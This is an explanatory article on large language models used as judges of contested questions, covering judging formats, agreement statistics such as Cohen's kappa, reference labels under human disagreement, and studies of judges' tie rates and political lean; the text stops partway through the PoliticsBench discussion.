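# Language models as judges of contested questions: their biases and how far their verdicts can be made reliable

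## What is an LLM judge, and what makes a question contested?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used to score, compare or decide on texts, claims or cases. LLMs are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The user gives the model the material and instructions in a prompt and treats its reply as a verdict. People use LLM judges where human graders would be slow and expensive, and where a simple program can't check the answers because many different ones could be good. Contested questions, on which informed people give different answers, fit that description, but verdicts on them are also the hardest to check.

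LLM judging took its present form in 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could stand in for the people who rate chatbots. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six models. LLM judges and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then picked the better of two answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Later work mostly relied on the higher figures, usually shortened to "over 80% agreement".

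LLM judges were first used to evaluate models, and public leaderboards still rank chatbots by LLM verdicts. Developers also turn verdicts into training rewards. A model produces several answers, and the judge's preference among them determines which kind of answer the training reinforces. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), also lists moderation, where a judge screens prompts and answers for harmful content. For peer review, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added an AI reviewer to its human ones, and *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes the results as mixed. In dispute resolution, the judge receives a contract or a set of rules together with the parties' evidence, and a single verdict can decide who gets paid, without the averaging over thousands of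 verdicts that is possible on a leaderboard.

### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

Li and colleagues write the procedure as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ). The judge J takes n candidates and returns a result R, which can be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or a selection of the best. The prompt also contains the question, the instructions, and sometimes a reference answer.

Economists disagree about whether a large rise in the minimum wage leads to job losses. Suppose one chatbot answers that it does, because employers who must pay more hire fewer people. Another answers that it doesn't, because employers offset most of the cost through lower staff turnover and slightly higher prices.

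In pairwise judging, the prompt contains the question, two answers labeled A and B, and an instruction to name the better one or declare a tie. The model returns one verdict, usually with a short explanation. In pointwise judging, the prompt includes only one of the answers, with an instruction to score it, say from 1 to 10. A separate call scores the other answer, and the user compares the two scores.

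A written rubric, which breaks "better" into named criteria, can go with either format. Feuer and colleagues used a rubric with five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Their judges compared A with B on each criterion, gave brief reasons, considered how much weight each criterion deserved for the subject, and then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale from A much better to B much better. For the two minimum-wage answers, the whole economic dispute falls under correctness, and a judge could assess conciseness and style without knowing any economics.

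Prompts also differ in how much work they ask the judge to do before its verdict. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for LLM judges, compares a prompt that asks only for the preferred answer with a longer one that has the judge write its own reference answer and analyse both candidates before deciding. Writing a reference answer first makes sense in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong solution in 14 of 20 trials with their default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included an answer GPT-4 had worked out beforehand. On the minimum wage, however, the judge's reference answer would itself take a side, and the judge would then compare both candidates against it.

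The formats can produce different results. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) points out that an answer that scores 5 can lose a direct comparison with one that scores 4. A judge may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge closely matched pairs of answers to 29 questions. The average pointwise scores of the two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. The same judges still picked winners when asked which answer was better, so a pairwise verdict can look more decisive than the difference in scores behind it.

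According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), pairwise verdicts agree better with human verdicts but are more influenced by length and tone, while pointwise scores are more easily swayed by answers written to fool the judge. Pairwise judging can also require more judgments, since ten answers need only ten pointwise scores but 45 comparisons if every answer is compared with every other.

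A judge given a rubric may not base its verdict on it. Feuer and colleagues tried to predict each judge's overall verdict from its own scores on the five criteria. The scores left about 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and around 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. Both models are small and no longer recent, so these percentages are weak evidence about today's judges, but anyone who relies on a rubric can easily repeat the check.

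### Three kinds of contested question

Informed people can disagree about a fact, such as whether a particular rise in the minimum wage reduced employment. That question has a correct answer, and better data could in principle settle it.

People can also agree on every fact and disagree about how a criterion applies. In 2025, bettors on a prediction market disputed whether a politician photographed in a dark jacket and matching trousers was wearing "a suit". To settle the dispute, they needed a definition, or someone with the authority to supply one, rather than more photographs. Research on LLM judges has a similar problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) traced the criterion "fluency" through studies that all used the same collection of human-rated news summaries. Human raters were originally instructed to consider whether individual sentences were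 well written and grammatical. One later prompt for LLM judges added spelling, punctuation and word choice; another kept the original wording but described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder; a third gave no definition. The rating scales also differed. As a result, the human raters and LLM judges were, to some extent, assessing different things when they rated "fluency".

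Finally, people disagree over values and taste, and neither data nor a definition would settle these disagreements. For example, people's values affect whether they think a society should accept some job losses in exchange for higher pay for the lowest earners. Their taste affects which of two travel posts about Hawaii they find more engaging, a comparison that comes from an MT-Bench task.

Everyday questions often mix these kinds. "Is the minimum wage too low?" contains a factual question about employment, a question about the criterion (low compared with what?) and a question of values about whose interests should count for more. A judge that answers "yes" takes a position on all three, and if another judge answers "no", their one-word verdicts do not show which of the three they disagree on.

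Better models help much more with some questions than with others. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, the newest from March 2026. On JudgeBench, where each item has an objectively correct answer, GPT-4o (from 2024) chose correctly 67% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro (from 2026) 96%. On MT-Bench, where the label is a human preference, the same two models matched the label 83% and 85% of the time, excluding ties, which is roughly how well GPT-4 did in 2023. Disagreement among the human raters most likely limits these scores, since Zheng's raters agreed with each other only 81% of the time. Some items probably have more than one defensible rating, which is called rating indeterminacy, and a better judge can't remove it.

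### Consistency, agreement and validity

Three properties of a judge are easy to confuse. Consistency means the judge returns the same verdict when the user repeats a request. Agreement means its verdicts match those of people. Validity means its verdicts measure what the user meant to measure.

An LLM judge may not give the same verdict each time it sees the same comparison. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, fixed the version of four judges, set their temperature (the control for randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero, and ran every comparison ten times. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the test set. The changes were concentrated in close calls. On the items where the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict at all, about 40% of verdicts flipped. The changes mostly cancelled out in the aggregate, and the same models took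 that judge's top places in all ten runs. This instability is therefore less of a problem for ranking chatbots than for ruling on a single close case.

A judge can be almost perfectly consistent and still make systematic errors. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Yet it consistently favored answers in one position. When each pair of answers appeared in both orders, the share of wins for the answer in first place differed from one half by 0.192.

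Agreement with human raters is a better test, but the raters may have faults of their own. If they and an LLM judge both reward confident prose, they will agree even though neither is measuring the strength of an argument. LLM judges are usually validated by correlating their scores with human scores, and Chehbouni and colleagues object that this correlation supports the judge only if the human scores measure the right thing. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes that in medical statistics, agreement with a gold standard is often called validity. Contested questions rarely have a gold standard that both sides accept, so it is safer to distinguish agreement from validity.

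### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement has a further weakness, which is that two raters will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose a person and an LLM judge each sort 200 claims into "supported" and "unsupported", with these results:

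| | Person: supported | Person: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: supported | 149 | 15 | 164 |
| Judge: unsupported | 15 | 21 | 36 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The judge and the person agree on 170 of the 200 claims, or 85%. But each of them labels 82% of the claims "supported". Two raters who labelled at random in those proportions would both choose "supported" 0.82 × 0.82 = 67% of the time and both choose "unsupported" 0.18 × 0.18 = 3% of the time, so chance agreement is about 70%. Kappa is then (0.850 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705), or about 0.49. A judge that called every claim supported would agree with the person 82% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

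The correction for chance agreement depends heavily on how evenly the raters use the labels. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes passed. If the same 53 agreements had been divided almost equally between passes and failures, kappa would have been 0.77. Kappa can also overrate a judge whose standards differ from those of the human raters. *Judging the Judges* (2024) explains that chance agreement is calculated from each rater's own label shares, so it is lower when a judge accepts far more claims than people do, which raises kappa. Scott's pi, a related measure, avoids this by pooling the two raters' shares.

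Published comparisons of agreement with kappa can also mislead if the two figures treat ties differently. Norman and colleagues report that judges with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench have a kappa near 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. Chance can't explain all of it, because if the three labels (A, B and tie) were used about equally, chance agreement would be a third and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The 85% excludes ties, but the kappa apparently includes them. The 2023 figures for GPT-4 fit this explanation. Without ties, its agreement was 85%, compared with 50% for random choice, which gives a kappa of 0.70. With ties, its agreement was 66%, compared with 33% for random choice, which gives a kappa of 0.49.

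### Bias and noise

A judge's errors come in two forms, bias and noise. Bias shifts verdicts consistently in one direction, as when a judge marks every essay too harshly. Noise is random variation that makes some marks too harsh and others too lenient.

Repeating a judgment reduces only the noise. Suppose each score equals the right score plus a fixed bias b and a random error with standard deviation σ. The average of k independent scores then has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/k, so more calls shrink only the second term. With a bias of 60 points and a standard deviation of 30, the typical error is 67 points for one call and 61 for the average of ten, and it never drops below 60. Taking a majority vote can even increase the error rate. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on a claim in 60% of runs, the majority of eleven independent runs will be wrong about 75% of the time.

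Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 LLM judges on student essays. On a set of Brazilian exam essays, all of them correlated about equally well with human scores (between 0.47 and 0.56), yet the harshest and the most lenient differed by 219 points on a scale of 1,000. Correlation cannot detect such a gap, because adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. Averaging repeated calls made each judge's scores more stable but did not correct their bias.

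Repeating a judgment can reduce a bias if the repeats vary whatever causes it, for example by swapping the order of two answers. Such variation also complicates some measurements of noise. Yagubyan found that 13.6% of repeated pairwise verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, and that it took eleven runs on average to recover the majority verdict of fifty runs with 95% probability. But Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of those differences may come from position bias rather than noise.

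## What should a verdict be measured against when people disagree?

Identifying an LLM judge's errors requires a reference label, the answer that its verdict should have matched. A contested question has several candidates for that label, and the choice among them can change whether a verdict counts as an error.

Suppose a state raises its minimum wage. A year later, 100 people read the available evidence and answer the question "Did the increase lead to job losses?" Fifty-five say yes and 45 say no. The evidence is incomplete, and the question is vague. It could mean "Did anyone lose work because of the increase?" or "Did total employment fall?", and the same reader might answer yes to the first and no to the second.

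### Five possible reference labels

Most evaluations measure a verdict against the majority human answer. If 55 of 100 people say "yes" and 45 say "no", the label is "yes", and a judge that answers "no" is counted as just as wrong as if all 100 had said "yes". *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs* (2024) cites studies in which people from different cultural or demographic backgrounds gave different ratings for "toxicity" and "hate speech", and warns that a single label can lead evaluators to overlook whole groups.

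A "consensus" label may not have a majority behind it. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* gives an example from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with 28 categories of emotion. Of the five people who tagged one comment, two chose approval, and no other emotion got more than one vote. The final dataset kept only emotions with at least two votes, so "approval" became the comment's sole label although three of the five hadn't chosen it.

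A second candidate is the full distribution of human answers, here 55% yes and 45% no. The judge must then supply a probability for each answer, and a common penalty is the sum of the squared differences between these probabilities and the human shares. A flat "yes" has a penalty of 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 and a flat "no" has 0.605, while an even split, which takes no side, has only 0.005. LLM judges can supply such probabilities because the model computes one for every verdict it might print. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that using the mean of the resulting distribution gives better results than using the single most likely verdict. But these probabilities describe how likely the model is to give each answer, which may be quite different from the share of people who give it.

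The label can also be a set of defensible answers. If informed people could reasonably answer yes or no, neither verdict is an error, but a judge that dismisses one of them as unreasonable is wrong. We can't tell from the 55/45 count whether both answers belong in the set.

An expert ruling replaces the count with a decision by someone who has authority over the question. If a panel of labor economists decides that the question concerns total employment, and that employment didn't fall, the label is "no" and the 55 people who answered "yes" were wrong. This suits disputes about which criterion to use, provided both sides accept the panel, but the experts may be just as divided.

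Finally, the label can be a later outcome. If better data show two years later that total employment did fall because of the rise, the label becomes "yes", whatever the panel ruled. Once the question is precise, this kind of label depends least on anyone's opinion, but it comes late or never. A single outcome is also a poor test of a probability. A judge that gave "yes" a 45% chance was not necessarily careless, and only its record over many cases could show whether it was.

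### Letting raters mark every acceptable answer

A rater who has to answer yes or no may think that both answers are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, trace this indeterminacy to missing context and to incomplete definitions of the quality being rated. It differs from ordinary disagreement because it can occur within a single rater. The paper compares forced-choice ratings, where the rater picks exactly one option, with response sets, where the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply.

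Forced choice hides the doubtful raters. Assume that people who accept both answers pick "yes" half the time when they have to choose. Three very different groups of 100 people would then all produce the same 55/45 split:

| Accept only yes | Accept only no | Accept both | Forced choice (yes/no) | Would accept yes | Would accept no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 0 | 55/45 | 55 | 45 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 55/45 | 70 | 60 |
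| 10 | 0 | 90 | 55/45 | 100 | 90 |

In the top row the two camps reject each other's answer. In the bottom row almost everyone would accept either.

Guerdan and colleagues model forced-choice ratings as O = Fθ. A rater's response set contains every option the rater considers reasonable. θ lists the share of raters with each response set, F holds the probabilities that a rater with a given set picks each option when forced to choose one, and O lists the resulting share of choices for each option. With two options there are three possible sets (either option alone, or both), so θ has three entries but O has only two, and O can't determine θ. They prove that the response sets can be recovered only if the task tells raters what to do when more than one answer seems right. For a yes/no question, it is enough to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

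The next step is to combine the ratings into one label per item, which also determines how to measure agreement. For the middle group in the table above, the choices look like this:

| Ratings collected | How to combine them | Label for the item | A matching measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Take the most common answer | Yes | Share of items on which judge and humans have the same label, or Cohen's kappa |
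| Forced choice | Keep the shares | 55% yes, 45% no | A distance between two distributions, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence |
| Response sets | Keep each answer that at least half the raters accept | Yes and no | Whether the judge's answer is in the set |
| Response sets | Keep the share that accepts each answer | Yes 70%, no 60% | Mean squared error |

The shares in the last row can add up to more than 100%, since a rater can accept both answers. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this row mainly because it lets whoever uses the judge decide how to treat doubtful items. One website may want to remove any comment that a sizeable minority could reasonably call toxic, while another may remove a comment only if nearly everyone would. Forced-choice labels don't leave that decision open, because they already depend on how the raters happened to resolve their doubts.

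### How forced choice can pick the wrong judge

Suppose two judges, X and Y, assess an item for which 70% of people accept "yes" and 60% accept "no", including 30% who accept both. When asked to mark every acceptable answer, X gives each response as often as people do over repeated runs. When forced to choose one answer, it always turns "both" into "no", so it answers "no" in 60% of runs and "yes" in 40%. Y never marks both answers, and it says "yes" in 55% of runs whether or not it is forced to choose. Scoring each judge's most frequent forced answer against the human majority counts Y as right and X as wrong.

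Suppose a newspaper adds a note to any article denying job losses if at least 60% of people would accept "yes". People's own response sets meet that threshold, and so do X's, at 70%. Y's figure is only 55%, so a newspaper relying on Y, the judge that won under forced choice, would wrongly leave the note out.

To see how often this happens, Guerdan and colleagues ran eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They sampled each model ten times per item in both formats. The models resolved doubt very differently. The researchers use β for the probability that a judge that picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For fluency, β ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across the models.

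In a toxicity task, choosing the judge with the highest hit rate, meaning the share of forced-choice labels that match people's, always led to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That choice is correct if people's β is zero. If β is 0.3, Mistral Small is the best judge, and choosing Sonnet instead reduces "decision consistency" by 34.5%. Decision consistency is the share of comments on which the judge and the human raters lead to the same decision, allow or suppress, once the user has set a threshold for how many "toxic" marks are too many. If Mistral Small matched people on 90% of comments, a relative loss of 34.5% would mean that Sonnet matched them on 59%. Another version of the paper gives the loss as 30%, and in the published abstract Guerdan and colleagues put the largest loss at 31%.

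The 34% figure comes from comparing two judges on one task, under an unchecked assumption about people, so it is neither an error rate nor a typical loss. The datasets contained only forced-choice human ratings, so the researchers tried a range of values for the human β. They consider 0.3 plausible because the two models closest to the human ratings, Sonnet and Mistral Small, had values of 0.32 and 0.44. But they also proved that a model can match people's forced choices without matching their uncertainty, which undermines this inference. Three other models had values between 0.04 and 0.11. On another task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Cohen's kappa still picked the best judge.

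The mechanism is hard to dispute because it follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on which models one tests. Even small amounts of doubt can matter. In the toxicity task, raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic outputs at a threshold of one half. A large set of items that people have rated in both formats is still missing, but it may not need to be very large. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. Marking every acceptable option demands more thought from raters, and the method doesn't cover continuous scales such as a factuality score from 1 to 100.

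### When judges disagree about weights

Two judges can also agree about every quality of two answers and still choose different winners, because they weigh those qualities differently. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tried to separate this kind of disagreement from disagreement about the qualities themselves. They gave 21 LLM judges 50,013 pairs of answers and asked each judge to pick an overall winner. Separately, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity and factual accuracy.

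Cao and colleagues then picked out the 11,524 pairs on which the judges were most divided. On these, two judges agreed about the overall winner 49.8% of the time, but about individual attributes 84.3% of the time. The overall figure is not very informative, because the researchers kept a pair only if at least a third of the judges with a definite verdict had chosen the less popular answer. With 21 definite verdicts, that rule alone forces overall agreement to between 48% and 53%. The attribute figure is more informative. Across the whole collection, attribute agreement was 88.2% and overall agreement 74.0%, so selecting the most divisive pairs barely reduced agreement about attributes.

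Nineteen judges split 8 to 11 over which of two answers about working out at home was better. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent reply found the first more insightful. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 hand-picked cases, with 57.6% agreement on which answer was better overall and 92.8% on attributes. That is too few cases to establish how common the pattern is among people.

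To estimate how much each attribute mattered, Cao and colleagues fitted a model that predicts a judge's overall choice from its attribute judgments:

P(judge prefers A) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which answer the judge rated higher on an attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. Each judge's weights were stable, with a split-half reliability of at least 0.91, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. For example, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to instruction-following than to correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. These weights summarize the judges' choices and needn't correspond to any calculation inside the models.

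Weights can't explain all of the disagreement. Cao and colleagues found that when two judges agreed on every attribute that could be compared, with at least 20 such attributes, they still picked different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 26% over all pairs. The two figures come from differently selected cases, but the gap between them suggests that disagreement about attributes also matters.

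Judges that chose different winners agreed less often on the attributes that matter in a factual dispute. They agreed on which answer was less harmful 91.5% of the time, but on factual accuracy only 64.2%, on the correctness of the final answer 66.0%, and on the quality of the strategy 68.4%. Guessing would give about 50%. These figures may be too high, because the analysis left out any attribute on which a judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places, and those were probably the close calls. Yet the same judges agreed 89.2% of the time on which answer contained more hallucinations (invented claims), which seems much the same question as factual accuracy. The high average therefore depends partly on the choice and wording of the attributes.

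Two judges comparing the two chatbot answers about the minimum wage may agree that one is clearer and the other more detailed, but still prefer different answers. The user can settle that disagreement by stating which quality counts for more. Weighting the qualities differently will not resolve a disagreement about which answer describes the employment evidence correctly.

Reference labels also reflect how much weight each attribute of an answer is given. In one of the datasets that Cao and colleagues used, the preferred answers tended to be longer, and in another they tended to be shorter. The same judge, if it favored detail, would look accurate on the first and inaccurate on the second. When the researchers kept each judge's attribute judgments but fitted new weights to each dataset's labels, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on pairs not used in the fitting. Changing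 the weights alone removed about a sixth of the apparent errors.

Stating the weights in a rubric may not be enough, because a judge's verdict need not follow from its own scores. Feuer and colleagues tested four judges and found that a regression on the five rubric scores left, on average, about 55% of the variation in verdicts unexplained, even when it allowed for curved relationships and interactions between scores. Reasoning before the verdict helped only a little. The unexplained share was still 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 52% for QwQ-32B. The criteria were also hard to tell apart, since ranking models by different criteria gave nearly the same order, with correlations often above 0.93.

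These results seem to conflict with *JudgeProfile*, where the attributes predicted about 82% of overall choices, but the studies differ in almost every respect. Feuer and colleagues asked for all five scores and the verdict in a single reply, used older models and one benchmark, and measured variation on a five-step scale instead of counting correctly predicted winners. A rubric with 87 attributes also leaves out much less. The variation that the smaller rubric doesn't explain could be noise or a quality that the judge rewards but the rubric omits, and the regression can't distinguish the two. A user who wants particular weights can avoid the problem by asking for each score separately and calculating the verdict from them, though the verdict will be no better than the scores.

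### Is human-level agreement enough?

Some people argue that good language-model judges already agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, and that no one can ask for more on a subjective task. Others argue that such agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are valid.

Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time in 2023, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time, which supports the first view. This doesn't make GPT-4 better than a person, because a judge that always gives the majority answer will agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If raters split 80 to 20 on every item, two of them agree 68% of the time, while the majority answer matches a randomly chosen rater 80% of the time. When raters agree with each other 81% of the time, the highest agreement any judge can reach with them is between 81% and 89%, depending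 on how the disagreements are spread over the items. So GPT-4 was close to the limit, at least at predicting which chatbot answer those raters would prefer.

Agreement with humans is a very weak standard on the most contested items. When a group splits 55 to 45 on a question, two people drawn from it at random agree 50.5% of the time. A judge that answered at random would agree with either of them 50% of the time, only half a percentage point below "human-level" agreement. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a related finding, that the correlation between automatic and human scores can look artificially high when the human raters are uncertain. Averaging over many items hides how weak the standard is on contested ones, because most of a judge's agreement comes from questions that hardly divide people.

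Human-level agreement isn't guaranteed on subjective tasks either. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, used LLM judges to score conversations in which a chatbot offers emotional support. They put the correlation between human raters on such material at about 0.45, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Individual judges from five model families correlated with one another at 0.47 to 0.63, and the five combined reached about 0.84. Yet on a set of real support conversations, the judges' scores correlated with the participants' own ratings at about 0.40, or 0.15 on a different measure that handles tied ratings properly.

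None of these comparisons is quite fair. Combining raters makes their scores more reliable, whether the raters are models or people. By the standard formula, five independent human raters who correlate at 0.45 would have a combined reliability of 5 × 0.45 / (1 + 4 × 0.45), or about 0.80, which is close to the judges' 0.84. The measure that gave 0.15 usually produces lower values than the one that gave 0.40, and the participants weren't using the judges' rubric. Still, the judges clearly agreed with one another more than with the people in the conversations, so agreement among judges can't substitute for agreement with people.

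The second view rests on Chehbouni and colleagues' objection that agreement with human ratings supports a judge only if those ratings are sound. Even then, agreement shows only that two measures of the same thing correlate. This is convergent validity, one of seven aspects of validity they list. They also cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in language generation, which found that researchers often left criteria undefined and gave raters vague instructions. Huang and colleagues add that only about 5% of human evaluations in the field could be repeated.

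For factual questions this objection is decisive. If the human majority is right on 70% of a set of yes/no questions and a judge is right on 95%, with unrelated errors, the judge will agree with the majority on only 68% of them. A worse judge that copied the majority would agree on all of them and be right on 70%. Procedures that guarantee a minimum rate of human agreement, which a later section explains, can't correct this because they only guarantee that verdicts match the human label, whether or not it is true. A later outcome is a much better test. Where none will arrive, an expert ruling with published reasons at least lets others look for mistakes.

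The objection that human taste is inconsistent has less force when the aim is to predict what people like. If a company wants to know which of two travel posts its readers will find more engaging, a judge's agreement with human raters is very nearly what validity means, provided the raters resemble those readers. The company wants to predict its readers' taste, even if that taste is inconsistent.

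Researchers can also test a judge without human labels. Huang and colleagues built artificial chatbots with known strengths and weaknesses and checked whether their judges ranked them as expected. Thirteen of 16 predictions held. Such tests can catch a judge that misses a quality altogether, but they measure it against the researchers' expectations instead of human ratings. Huang and colleagues accept that their checks don't replace a trial in which people use the same rubric.

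If a dispute is about values, no reference label can make one verdict correct. A distribution of answers can show how people divide over whether higher wages are worth the lost jobs, and a set of defensible answers can show which positions a judge has no grounds to dismiss. Someone who needs a single verdict still has to decide how much the lost jobs count against the higher wages before anyone can check whether the judge applied that decision.

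## Do judges take sides on questions that divide people?

When a dispute is about values, an LLM judge that names a winner takes a side. Most judging prompts also let it declare a tie. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, measured how often models use that option. The researchers, who work at Meta, collected about 900 questions on which people tend to split between two answers, and named the collection the No-Consensus Benchmark. It combines ten datasets in seven categories:

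| Category | Datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 2 | Should one patient undergo a procedure that will paralyze them, to save four others from paralysis? |
| Causal ambiguity | 1 | A father stops to help a stranger, so a neighbor drives his son home and a drunk driver hits them. Did the father cause the injury? |
| Subjective topics | 1 | Is live music more enjoyable than recorded music? |
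| Story inference | 1 | Which of two events better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its ending? |
| Known unknowns | 1 | Are there parallel universes? |
| Controversial questions | 2 | Were Adam and Eve real historical figures? |
| Cultural and social norms | 2 | Is it rude to bite your nails in public? |

Where the researchers knew how many people had chosen each answer, they generally kept a question only if neither answer had more than 70% support. Six of the ten datasets had no such counts.

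Each model was tested in three roles. When answering, the model received only the question and could take either side or call the matter debatable. When judging, it assessed two arguments of up to 100 words, one for each side, written by another copy of the same model. It compared them pairwise, with a tie allowed, and also scored each one separately from 0 to 10. In the debate role, two copies of the model argued for three rounds, and a third read the transcript and chose a winner or declared a tie.

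A model's neutrality is the share of cases in which it called the question debatable, declared a tie, or gave both arguments the same score. These averages give each of the ten datasets equal weight:

| Model | Answering | Pairwise judging | Pointwise judging | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 6% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 11% | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 0.3% | 38% | 23% |
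| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 0.4% | 29% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 13% | 33% | 38% |

All five models took sides far more often as pairwise judges than when they answered the questions directly. GPT-4o described 94% of the questions from the debate website ProCon as debatable, but as a pairwise judge it declared a tie on only 18% of them. Llama 3.1 70B described 87% of the known unknowns as debatable, but never declared a tie on them as a pairwise judge.

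Neutrality differed greatly between topics, which the averages don't show. On story inference, four of the five models took a side at least 74% of the time even when answering. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems equally neutral when answering and when scoring arguments one at a time, but switching from answering to scoring lowered its neutrality from 90% to 18% on the ProCon questions and raised it from 17% to 82% on story inference.

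### What a low tie rate shows

Some of the neutrality in the answers came from the prompt, which offered "debatable" as an option. When Radharapu and colleagues removed that option for GPT-4o and classified its free-form replies afterwards, its average neutrality on nine of the datasets fell from 71% to 38%. On yes/no questions with conflicting evidence on the web, it fell from 85% to 31%. The 31% is still well above GPT-4o's 11% as a pairwise judge, but the gap is much smaller than in the table.

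A judge can also prefer an argument without endorsing its conclusion. The judging prompts asked about qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and one of two short essays may be better on these measures. To try to rule this out, the researchers gave GPT-4o only one-word answers, such as "yes" and "no". It declared a tie on 98% of the ProCon questions, compared with 18% when it saw full arguments. This suggests that GPT-4o wasn't grading the positions themselves. However, it gave both answers very low scores because they contained so little, so the test doesn't show that it had no preference.

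Identical pointwise scores are weak evidence of neutrality too. If a judge gives 8 to half of all arguments and 9 to the rest, regardless of their content, two arguments will get the same score half the time.

The tie rate depends heavily on the setup. Llama 3.1 8B could declare a tie both when judging debates and when comparing two short arguments, but it did so 62% of the time for debates and almost never for short arguments. The debates were longer, and their prompt came from a different study.

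Radharapu and colleagues also had judges assess debates between other models. The share of ties hardly changed, so they infer that a judge keeps its initial stance whoever is debating. But a judge could declare a tie in 20% of debates in both cases and still choose different winners in the rest, so finding a lean requires counting which side wins. The researchers do report that their judges tended to answer "no" to scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary tract infections, and to favor saving more lives in moral dilemmas.

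All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages may not hold for current judges. Each model also judged arguments written by the same model, so if it writes more convincingly for one side, the arguments it compares are not equally strong. Radharapu and colleagues also doubt whether every question belongs in the benchmark, noting that people may disagree about whether the existence of Adam and Eve is an open question.

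The experiment does show that a model's caution in conversation poorly predicts how it will behave as a judge. A developer who has only checked that a chatbot gives balanced answers about the minimum wage doesn't know how it will choose when asked for the better of two essays on the subject.

### A lean that all the judges share

If judges pick sides at random, the effect is mostly noise, but collecting more verdicts won't remove a consistent political lean. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested models' political values by having them play a character through 20 scenarios on subjects such as labor unions and free healthcare.

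Three LLM judges score each response on ten traits, and a formula turns these scores into a total between −100 (right) and +100 (left). Khetan and Khetan chose judges whose own responses together spanned the left-to-right range of the models they tried: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-4.1.

The judges agreed closely, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.84 to 0.91. As a separate check, the researchers had them score three control answers. A clearly left-leaning answer averaged +50.1 and a clearly right-leaning one −62.3, so the judges could tell them apart. A balanced answer, which should have scored about 0, averaged +15.5, with a standard deviation of only 1.6.

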